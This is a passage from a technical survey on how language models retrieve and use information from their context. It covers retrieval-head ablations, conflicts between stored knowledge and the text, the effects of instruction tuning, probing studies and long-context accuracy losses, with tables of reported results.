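Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes when they need to fetch information. Wu and colleagues saw early signs of this in Mistral 7B. On knowledge and mathematics tests, removing retrieval heads hardly changed the model's scores when it answered directly, but lowered them considerably when it reasoned step by step, because it then had to refer back to the question and its earlier steps.

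In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records through a text of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count them. When the models answered directly, a group of heads at the answer position attended to many records at once. When the models reasoned first, they listed the records one by one, and just before each new item, some heads attended mainly to the next record in the text.

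To test whether the models needed these heads, the researchers removed them and compared the effect with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| What the removal changed | Qwen3-8B, chosen heads | Qwen3-8B, random heads | Gemma-4-E4B, chosen heads | Gemma-4-E4B, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: average change in the count, relative to the true number | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
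| Reasoning: more failures to list the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Reasoning: more wrong final counts | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The chosen heads clearly matter for finding the next record. The final count is weaker evidence, since removing random heads also made it wrong much more often. Small errors add up over a long list. If a model has a 2% chance of missing each record, it will list all 20 correctly only 67% of the time. Also, the test with reasoning removed 128 of Qwen3-8B's heads, or 11% of the total, and Li and colleagues found that removing the top 10% of heads often made Qwen3-VL-8B repeat itself endlessly.

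In another experiment, Shan and colleagues kept the written list but erased the model's internal representations of the original records. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the representations of the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. These models were answering from the list they had written and no longer needed the original records. So if a model reasons about a contract before answering, low attention from the answer to a clause is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The model may have attended to the clause hundreds of tokens earlier, when it wrote "sixty" in its reasoning.

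### Separate data and matched controls

Ablation results are more convincing when the test uses new examples and the random heads used for comparison come from the same layers as the retrieval heads. Layers matter because retrieval heads cluster in a few of them. In Park and colleagues' models, 71 to 82 of the top 100 pointers were in ten of the 36 layers. Most heads drawn at random from the whole model come from other layers, where removing any head might do less harm. The main ablation studies differ in whether they use new examples and whether they match layers.

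| Study | Separate data for the test? | Random heads from the same layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, new planted sentences | No |
| Bayram | Same passphrase task throughout | Only in the test of RoPE |
| Lin and colleagues | No, same token | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes for the document questions | Only in an extra test with planted items |
| Gema and colleagues | Yes, 800 new questions from the same benchmark | No |
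| Park and colleagues | Yes, a different benchmark | No |
| Shan and colleagues | Yes, new prompts | Yes |

Only Shan and colleagues met both conditions in their main tests. When researchers matched the layers, the chosen heads still mattered more than the random ones, so the layers probably don't explain the basic finding. The size of the effect in the other studies is less certain.

The way a program removes a head can matter even more than the choice of controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) studied a copying task in GPT-2 Small. A correct program sets a head's output to zero before the matrix $W_O$, which mixes the outputs of all heads. Doing this after $W_O$ gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. With the correct method, removing the top five heads had a larger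 effect on new examples than removing almost any of 1,000 random selections, including selections from the same layers.

### What a necessary head says about a wrong answer

Nearly all of these experiments begin with a model that can do the task. Bayram's models found every passphrase until they lost their retrieval heads. This shows that the heads were necessary for those successes, but a model that answers "thirty" with all its heads intact may be failing for another reason. The retrieval heads may have supplied "sixty", and stored knowledge may then have outweighed it in later layers. Or earlier layers may have represented the question incorrectly and given the heads a poor query, so the heads attended to the wrong clause even though they were working properly.

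The retrieval score can't separate these cases, because a head gets credit only if the model also generates the token the head attends to. If a head attends perfectly to "sixty" and the model writes "thirty", the head scores zero for that token. Retrieval scores would therefore be low in wrong answers almost by definition.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by examining where the retrieval heads attended when unaltered models failed. Sometimes the heads attended to an irrelevant part of the text, and the model extracted the wrong information. When the model made something up, the heads mostly attended to the first token. This is the most direct evidence linking retrieval heads to context underuse, but it is only observational. Heads often attend to the first token by default when nothing matches their query, so the pattern could just as well be a symptom of a poor query.

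Park and colleagues found that a head can attend to the right picture even when the model answers incorrectly. With ten pictures to choose from, a single head gave the most attention to the right one in 79% to 84% of cases, but the same models answered yes-or-no questions about that picture correctly only 66% to 68% of the time. If Qwen3-VL-8B had always used the picture this head attended to most, recognised every object when that picture was the right one, and guessed when it wasn't, it would have scored about 92% instead of 67.6%. The models may also have failed to recognise some of the objects, so underuse may not account for the whole gap. But the gap makes a failure to locate the picture an unlikely explanation for many of the errors.

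To show that a retrieval head caused a particular wrong answer, researchers would have to repair the head and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching can do this by replacing the head's output with its output from a run in which the model answers "sixty". If this corrects the answer and the same change to similar heads doesn't, the head's output was at least part of the problem. Researchers would still need to trace the head's query to find out whether the fault began in the head or in an earlier layer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) proposes strengthening retrieval heads through training, which could show whether better heads reduce errors overall, but not which of the original errors the heads had caused.

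## Why does stored knowledge sometimes override the text?

A model may answer with something it learned in training even when its attention heads fetch the right fact from the text. To study this, researchers put a false statement in the prompt and then ask about it: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The answer shows whether the model used the text ("London") or its stored knowledge ("Warsaw").

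The relative probability of the two answers depends on their logits, which each attention head and feed-forward layer can raise or lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heads copying from the text push "London" ahead by 3.0, while other heads push "Warsaw" ahead by 2.0 and feed-forward layers add another 1.5. "Warsaw" then leads by 0.5, which gives it a probability of 62% if we ignore all other words. If we removed the heads that favour "Warsaw" and the copying heads stayed the same, "London" would lead by 1.5 and have a probability of 82%.

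### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with each other's capitals and gave the resulting 62,992 prompts to Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models gave the stored answer more often for countries that appear often in Pythia's training text. They gave the false capital less often when it was a well-known city, so for Poland they were less likely to answer Beijing than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models gave the stored answer more often than smaller ones.

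The researchers then calculated how strongly each attention head pushed the model towards one answer or the other. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, they found a "memory head" in layer 15. When they multiplied this head's value vectors by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the text rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share taken from memory fell from 43% to 4%.

The experiment shows that the head's output can suppress stored capitals, but the minus sign exaggerates the head's usual role. If the head normally adds 2.0 to the logit of "Warsaw", it now subtracts 1.4, a change of 3.4. Switching the head off would change the logit by only 2.0. Strengthening the same head raised the share of stored answers only to about 50%.

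The head also seems to specialise in geography. Many of the words it promotes most strongly are geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to other kinds of fact, such as which company developed the Apple A5 chip, both the stored answer and the text's answer became less common. The head probably supplies place names and has no general role in choosing between memory and text.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, extended the idea to groups of heads, which they called memory heads and context heads. When they blocked attention between chosen words in GPT-2 XL, they found that the last position first takes in the question, and attention heads in later layers then fetch an answer. Geva and colleagues had found the same order of steps for facts without a conflict.

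The two kinds of head get their answers from different words of the false statement. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to "London" made the stored answer more likely, but blocking attention to "Poland" made it less likely. So the memory heads were also attending to the text, taking "Warsaw" from the position of "Poland", where earlier layers had put it. An attention map could therefore show strong attention to the false statement even when the model gave the stored answer.

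Jin and colleagues removed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing heads to favor memory raised the average share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads to favor the text raised the share based on the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for other facts, such as official languages. The researchers did not test what else the models lost along with these heads.

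Their results already suggested that wording matters. Llama 2 7B gave the text's answer in 53.7% of cases when the false capital came in a single sentence, but in only 4.0% when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the sentence as a short document. For GPT-2 XL, the same change raised the rate from 40.8% to 52.8%.

### Heads that change sides

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether a head keeps its role when the wording changes. They stated a false capital either in one sentence or in a paragraph of coherent made-up evidence, and switched off heads in Gemma-2B one at a time. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the text's answer in the one-sentence version. "London" and "Warsaw" stand for the false and the true capital of any country.

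| Head removed | One sentence: "London" | One sentence: "Warsaw" | Paragraph: "London" | Paragraph: "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads, those in layers 9 and 13, worked against "London" after one sentence and in favour of it after a paragraph. The paper calls all four "context heads", although Jin and colleagues would call a head that works against the text a memory head. Four heads in one small model can't show how common this reversal is, but they refute the idea that every influential head either always favours the text or always works against it.

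Removing many helpful heads at once can also work less well than removing a few. After a misleading paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues think this happens because each removal changes what later heads receive, and so may change what they do.

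They also showed how one head could come to serve both sources. They analysed a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, which has to recall stored facts and also copy words from the text. A single second-layer head can do both jobs, and in a simplified version of this model, ordinary training produces such a head. When the two jobs conflict, the model gives the stored answer if

$$e^{C_1}C_3<e^{C_2}C_4.$$

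In the capital example, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the head's attention scores for "London" and "Poland". $C_3$ is how strongly the head copies "London" to the output, and $C_4$ is how strongly it turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". With the invented values $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 3$, the side for "London" is 20.1 and the side for "Poland" is 22.2, so the model answers "Warsaw". It does so even though the head gives "London" 2.7 times as much attention as "Poland", because the OV circuit's bias towards memory outweighs the QK circuit's bias towards the text.

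Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to handle heads that sometimes favor the text and sometimes favor stored knowledge. They first use four example facts to find about five heads that help under every wording when strengthened or weakened. They then run the model without changes and save these heads' outputs. In a second run, they add scaled copies of the saved outputs for heads they want to strengthen and subtract them for heads they want to weaken. The corrections thus come from a run in which no head received altered input.

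The next table gives the percentage of correct stored answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Gemma-2B: no false text | Gemma-2B: one sentence | Gemma-2B: paragraph | Llama 2 7B: no false text | Llama 2 7B: one sentence | Llama 2 7B: paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Removing heads, as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
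| JuICE with a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

In Llama 2, JuICE was no better than removing heads when the false text was one sentence, but much better when it was a paragraph. We would expect this if heads chosen for one wording behave differently under another. JuICE also worked for facts about athletes and companies, although Li and colleagues had chosen the heads using only facts about capital cities.

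Correcting context underuse means shifting the model the opposite way, towards the text, and the gains from this were smaller. On five tests where the model should follow the text, JuICE raised the average score of Llama 3 8B from 43.4% to 66.8%. On one of these, NQ-Swap, where the answer in each passage has been replaced with a different one, the score rose only from 18.5% to 35.3%. A method that leaves the heads unchanged and alters only how the model picks its next word reached 34.7% on the same test.

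In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied a related conflict, in which a model had learned two contradictory facts about the same person during training. They looked for attention heads that resolve such conflicts in four models with up to 4 billion parameters. The conflict appeared in the last few layers, but they found no evidence of universal conflict-resolving heads.

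### Feed-forward layers

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, attribute more of the problem to feed-forward layers. They studied answers and summaries that Llama 2 7B Chat had written from given texts. People had marked the statements that the texts didn't support. For each attention head, the researchers took the 10% of the text's tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar those tokens' final vectors were to the vector of the word being written. They also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction, using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer.

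For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the resemblance was higher on average in accurate answers than in answers with unsupported statements. Late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more when the answer contained unsupported statements. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers add too much stored knowledge, while heads that normally copy from the text fail to retain its content. In their analysis, it was more common for the model to lose information these heads had attended to than for the heads to miss it.

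To test this, they started from accurate answers, added noise to the attention of the copying heads, and amplified the suspect feed-forward layers. Each change made the accurate answers less likely, and by more than the same change to other heads or layers. So these parts of the model matter for accurate answers but, as with retrieval heads, this doesn't prove that they caused the bad ones. The feed-forward measure is also only a rough stand-in for stored knowledge, because it counts every change to the prediction, including changes based on the text. As a detector of unsupported statements, the two measures combined had an AUC of 0.746 on these data, compared with 0.729 for the best rival method. (An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

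Jin and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Switching off late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL hardly changed its answers about capitals, and late attention layers promoted the final answer far more often than feed-forward layers did. The two studies used different models and very different tasks, a one-word answer and a long text, so each could be right about its own case.

Models that also process images show a division of labour closer to the one Sun and colleagues describe. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with text to complete, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Adding the picture lowered the probability LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" from 78% to 17% and raised that of "sun" to 26%. Across more than 400 such pictures, the models rated the common-sense answer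 as more likely than the one in the picture only about a quarter of the time.

In LLaVA-NeXT, attention layers tended to promote the answer shown in the picture, while feed-forward layers tended to promote the common-sense answer, most strongly in the last layer. The 20 heads that most promoted the picture's answer gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for the 20 heads that most promoted the common-sense answer. Ortu and colleagues shifted the models' answers by weakening the first group's attention to the image and strengthening the second group's attention to the text. In this setting, the attention weights of well-chosen heads helped show which source had more influence on the answer.

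### What instruction tuning changes

In instruction tuning, developers train a model on example prompts and answers to teach it to follow requests. This should make the model better at using the text it is given, but Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that reliance on the text rises early in tuning and then falls. They observed this in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models with several common training sets.

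Goyal and colleagues trace the fall in reliance on the text to training examples in which the text agrees with the model's stored knowledge. If a prompt contains both a question about the capital of France and a statement that it is Paris, the model can answer correctly without using the statement, so training can strengthen recall of stored facts instead of use of the text. Remedies based on this analysis brought only limited gains.

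Another possible cause is that few training examples require the model to use a supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that such examples are rare in three instruction-tuning datasets, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's words too little weight. Marking these examples with a special token during training improved performance on tasks that depend on a supplied text, provided the token was also in the prompt at test time. The paper's later version adds that the loss of context-awareness appears when the prompt is in chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the model's.

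Instruction tuning can also make models rely more on the text and less on stored knowledge. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found this effect in models tuned on examples with supplied texts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared models before and after this later training. The share of answers from stored knowledge fell by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models and by 5.0 in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but rose by 20.9 in the Instruct versions. The effect seems to depend on the training data and method.

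### How often does stored knowledge win now?

Older studies seemed to disagree about how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept to their stored answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed a contradicting text about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to the texts used. Longpre and colleagues had swapped names in existing passages, so the rest of each passage still fitted the true answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false one.

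Jeripity Venkata then tested five models in May 2026 on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as a wrong director for a film. In a second condition, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the false answer.

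| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When the context contained a single false sentence, four of the five models rarely answered from stored knowledge. Without the sentence, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they may often have lacked the knowledge to resist it. But Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 93% and 98% of the questions they had got right, even when the prompt reminded them of their earlier answer.

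An earlier answer in the model's own turn had a larger effect, especially for well-known facts. With that earlier answer present, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about popular ones. DeepSeek's figure was low in this condition partly because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

The instruction mattered most, because when the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so every time. A developer who wants a model to follow a contract over its stored knowledge of typical contracts can therefore gain a lot by saying so in the prompt. However, the models only had to follow single made-up sentences, which is much easier than following a clause in a long document.

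In a September 2026 study, Fouilhé and colleagues examined what makes a model choose its stored answer over the text. They repeated the false-capital experiment with 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again gave the stored answer more often, partly because they know more. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so they had no stored answer to prefer. But size alone doesn't determine which answer a model gives, since much more capable models such as GPT-5.5 follow the text almost every time.

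The effect of a country's fame held in 17 of the 31 models, but it disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two were trained on far more text than Pythia, so they may have stored even obscure capitals well enough for fame to make no difference. A coherent passage supporting the false capital made that answer more likely in every model.

Details that should be irrelevant had some of the largest effects. Replacing a question about the capital with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer by as much as 95 percentage points. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the probability of the text's answer in Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered that probability by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in Ministral-3 models. A result from one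 prompt template is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on memory or text in general.

In all the families, the logit lens showed a clear separation between the stored answer and the text's answer only in the second half of the layers. This method shows only what a layer's output would already predict, so earlier layers may still have contributed to the outcome.

### Words that gain from merely being in the prompt

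A model may answer "London" only because the word appeared in the prompt, without using the statement about Poland. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models raise the probability of almost any word that has already appeared in the prompt, and named this effect contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. In one example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer.

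The probability of such words typically rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Since it usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001, most of them remain unlikely even after a hundredfold increase. But the effect can matter when the word is a plausible answer. For example, putting the single word "Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" distracted Llama 3.1 8B.

This differs from what induction heads do, because the words before "Asia" don't have to occur again. The effect still depends partly on meaning. The false statement that bananas are green inside raised "green" as an answer about mangoes more than the true statement that bananas are white inside raised "white". Related text can also help the model give the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but favoured "Spanish" after a sentence about the main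 language of Russia.

Niu and colleagues found that 3% to 10% of heads, depending on the type of fact, were involved in this effect. Switching these heads off brought the models' answers close to what they would have been without the distracting text. Being swayed by distracting text is the opposite of letting stored knowledge override the text, and it complicates the experiments with false capitals. Part of the push towards "London" may come from the word simply appearing in the prompt, so those experiments can overstate how well a model uses what the text says. Comparing the false statement with a prompt that only mentions London would help to separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the word.

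### When stored knowledge should win

A model that answers "Warsaw" when the text falsely says otherwise has not underused its context, because the right answer wasn't there. Most experiments on knowledge conflicts use false statements like this, which we would usually want a model to reject outside the experiment. But a contract determines what the notice period is, so a model that answers "thirty days" when the contract says otherwise has made a mistake.

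Making a model rely more on its context does not always improve its answers. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that repeating the text or asking the model to explain its answer increased reliance on the context. This helped on tasks that depend only on the text and hurt on tasks where the answer should come from stored knowledge.

Ideally, a model would follow correct texts and resist wrong ones. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) measured both in Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered 65.7% of questions correctly with a correct text and 13.5% with a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an equal mix of correct and wrong texts raised these scores to 77.6% and 26.9%. Also rewarding sound use of stored knowledge raised accuracy with wrong texts further, to 43.9%, but left accuracy with correct texts slightly lower, at 75.1%. When only 1% of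 the training texts were wrong, accuracy with wrong texts rose only to 17.3%.

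## Can a model find the right information and still not use it?

Stored knowledge can't explain every failure, because models also make mistakes with random identifiers and invented variable names, which they learned nothing about in training. Sometimes a model makes a mistake even though it seems to have located the right place in the text. Researchers look for such cases by training probes to read information from the model's internal state, such as where the answer is in the text.

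### A probe for the answer's position

The phrase "know but don't tell" comes from Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. They gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters either 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 documents, and asked for something that only one pair or document contained. They put that pair or document in one of 11 positions. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the position from the last token's vector, and tested it on items left out of its training.

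With the identifiers, the probe on the best layer was almost perfect, even when the model gave a wrong answer or replied that the identifier wasn't there. The best probe for the documents was more accurate than the model's own answers.

The probe had a much easier task than the model, though. It chose among 11 positions, so guessing would be right 9% of the time, while the model had to reproduce an identifier of 32 random digits and letters. Someone can know that the notice period is in clause 15 without knowing that it is sixty days. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a location and citing from it are different abilities.

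They also found that the probes needed more layers to locate documents in the middle of the context. The model's answers tended to be worse when the probe's accuracy peaked in a later layer. Perhaps a model that locates a document late has too few layers left to extract the answer. But documents in some positions may be harder both to locate and to use, and the researchers didn't change anything inside the models to test which explanation is right.

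### The right word in the state, the wrong word in the answer

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the answer itself. In their first task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. In the second, the prompt gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first. All values are single tokens from a list of about 50 words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

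The researchers divided the errors into two groups. If the model's most likely next token was something not on the list, such as a punctuation mark, the model had not entered "answer mode". If the token was on the list but wrong, the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In the first task, wrong candidates made up 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors with 256 tokens of filler after each value, and 98% of Llama 3.2 3B's errors with 2,048 tokens.

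These shares depend heavily on the filler, which in the main experiments repeated the competing word ("banana") 12 times. When the filler was a single meaningless token repeated, wrong candidates made up only 21% of Qwen's errors at 256 tokens and 1% at 512. The model still failed almost every time, but mostly it didn't give any word from the list. So the experiments don't show that models usually fail by choosing the wrong candidate.

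On trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong candidate, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the right one from the last layer.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe, middle layer, wrong-candidate trials | Probe, last layer, wrong-candidate trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
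| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The best result, 73.9%, is far above chance, so the last layer contained some information about the right word. But the right word was always the earlier of the two, and the probe was trained on labelled examples. It could have scored well by learning to pick the earlier word, even if the model's state recorded only which word came first and not which key it belonged to. Asking for KEY2 in half of the trials would have ruled this out.

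### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues define the gap between what a model's state contains and what its answer reflects using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $V$ be the right word, $H$ the model's internal state just before the answer, and $Y$ the listed word that the model rates highest. Then

$$I_{\text{avail}}=I(V;H),\qquad I_{\text{used}}=I(V;Y),\qquad \eta=\frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}.$$

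The model computes $Y$ from $H$, so used information can't exceed available information, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. With 50 equally likely words, knowing the right one for certain is worth $\ln 50 = 3.91$ nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

A result called Fano's inequality turns an error rate $\varepsilon$ into a minimum amount of information, where $M$ is the number of words:

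$$I\ \ge\ \ln M+\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\ln(M-1)$$

In the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, the right word had the highest score among the 50 candidates in 25.5% of trials, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.745. The formula gives $3.912-0.568-2.899=0.445$ nats. For the probe's accuracy of 73.9%, it gives 2.32 nats. By this estimate, the state contained about five times as much information about the right word as the answer did.

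The comparison is only an illustration. Karim and colleagues call the probe's figure a proxy, because it covers only trials with errors. The model's figure is a minimum, so the answers may reflect more than 0.445 nats. For example, a model that always answered with the word after the right one on the list would never be correct, but its answers would carry the full 3.91 nats, because anyone who knew the pattern could work out the right word from them.

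### Patching and restating

To find where the errors arise, Karim and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the models on prompts with random filler, which the models tended to answer correctly, and on the same prompts with decoys, then copied one layer's output from the first run into the second. Copying a single late attention layer's output restored up to 36% of the right word's lead over its rival in Gemma 2 2B, 23% in Llama 3.2 3B and 18% in Qwen2.5-3B. So attention may still be part of the problem, since late heads could be copying the wrong word when there are decoys.

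Copying the last feed-forward layer's output from the successful run into the failed one reduced the right word's lead in Qwen and Gemma. Karim and colleagues conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer and are a bottleneck. But the result suggests that this layer reduced that lead more in the successful run than in the failed one. The layer may limit the model's confidence in general, but it doesn't explain why the decoys cause errors.

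The researchers also restated the correct value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. With 2,048 tokens, it raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the two-key task from 0% to 85%. On the first-value task at that length, the model no longer entered answer mode, and its accuracy stayed near zero. In a more natural task with notes, restating raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43% to 60% at 2,048 tokens and Gemma 2 9B's from 82% to 100%.

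This shows that the models could do the task when the fact was close by. Restating the fact isn't a practical remedy, because whoever restates it must already know which fact the question needs. About eight restatements also partly offset the 12 decoys, so repetition may have helped as well as closeness. The code includes control conditions that restate something irrelevant or the wrong value, but Karim and colleagues don't report results for them.

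### Long inputs with perfect retrieval

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for unused information without using probes. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, plus a task of adding up variables, and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

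Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. The reported drops across models and tasks range from 13.9% to 85%. "Perfect retrieval" here means that the models could recite the evidence when asked, which shows that it was still accessible. They may still not have retrieved it when asked to solve the problem.

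The researchers then tried to remove other explanations one at a time, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Condition | What it is meant to rule out | Drop in accuracy at 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace between evidence and question | Distraction by the content of the essays | At least 7 points, and 48 for Llama's sums |
| Whitespace first, then evidence and question together | Distance between evidence and question | Up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral |
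| Filler between evidence and question, with attention to it blocked | Attention lost to the filler | 7.9 to 50 points |

The blocked condition also removes softmax dilution, since the filler gets no attention. No condition removes both the distance and the visible filler, but there would be little point in testing that combination. Both models use RoPE, so their attention scores depend on how far apart tokens are, not on their absolute positions. If the evidence stood next to the question and the model couldn't attend to the filler, its calculations would be almost the same as for the short prompt. The blocked condition therefore measures the effect of a long gap in the text, and the title's claim about length *alone* is too strong.

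The larger commercial models did better with whitespace. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved at mathematics. But Claude lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, by far the largest drop. Its reported figures for variable sums and programming are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error, so its results call for some caution.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) replies directly to Du and colleagues. Blocked filler again lowered general-knowledge accuracy, by 11 to 18 points in two models. But Liu also tested ordinary neutral filler that the model could attend to, a comparison Du and colleagues lacked. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in 32,000 tokens. It was right 96% to 99% of the time with visible filler and only 48% to 54% with the same filler blocked. Blocking the filler leaves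 a long empty gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training, and this gap seems to cause the drop in accuracy.

Whitespace was also a poor neutral filler. The same model answered 59.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it answered 57.5% correctly with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace.

Competing statements did hurt retrieval. When Liu filled the context with other statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But at 32,000 tokens, an average of about 50 of these statements gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the text marked which code was correct, so many of these errors don't show that the model failed to use its context. Across shorter contexts in five models, the attention that selected heads gave to the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the filler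 hurt, while context length accounted for at most 8%. In contexts without a contradictory code, attention accounted for only 2% to 10%, though there was also much less loss to explain.

Liu's results don't rule out that longer inputs impair reasoning, and newer models do show this effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before a complete problem, so the model didn't have to find information far away in the context. The table shows their results for olympiad mathematics.

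| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

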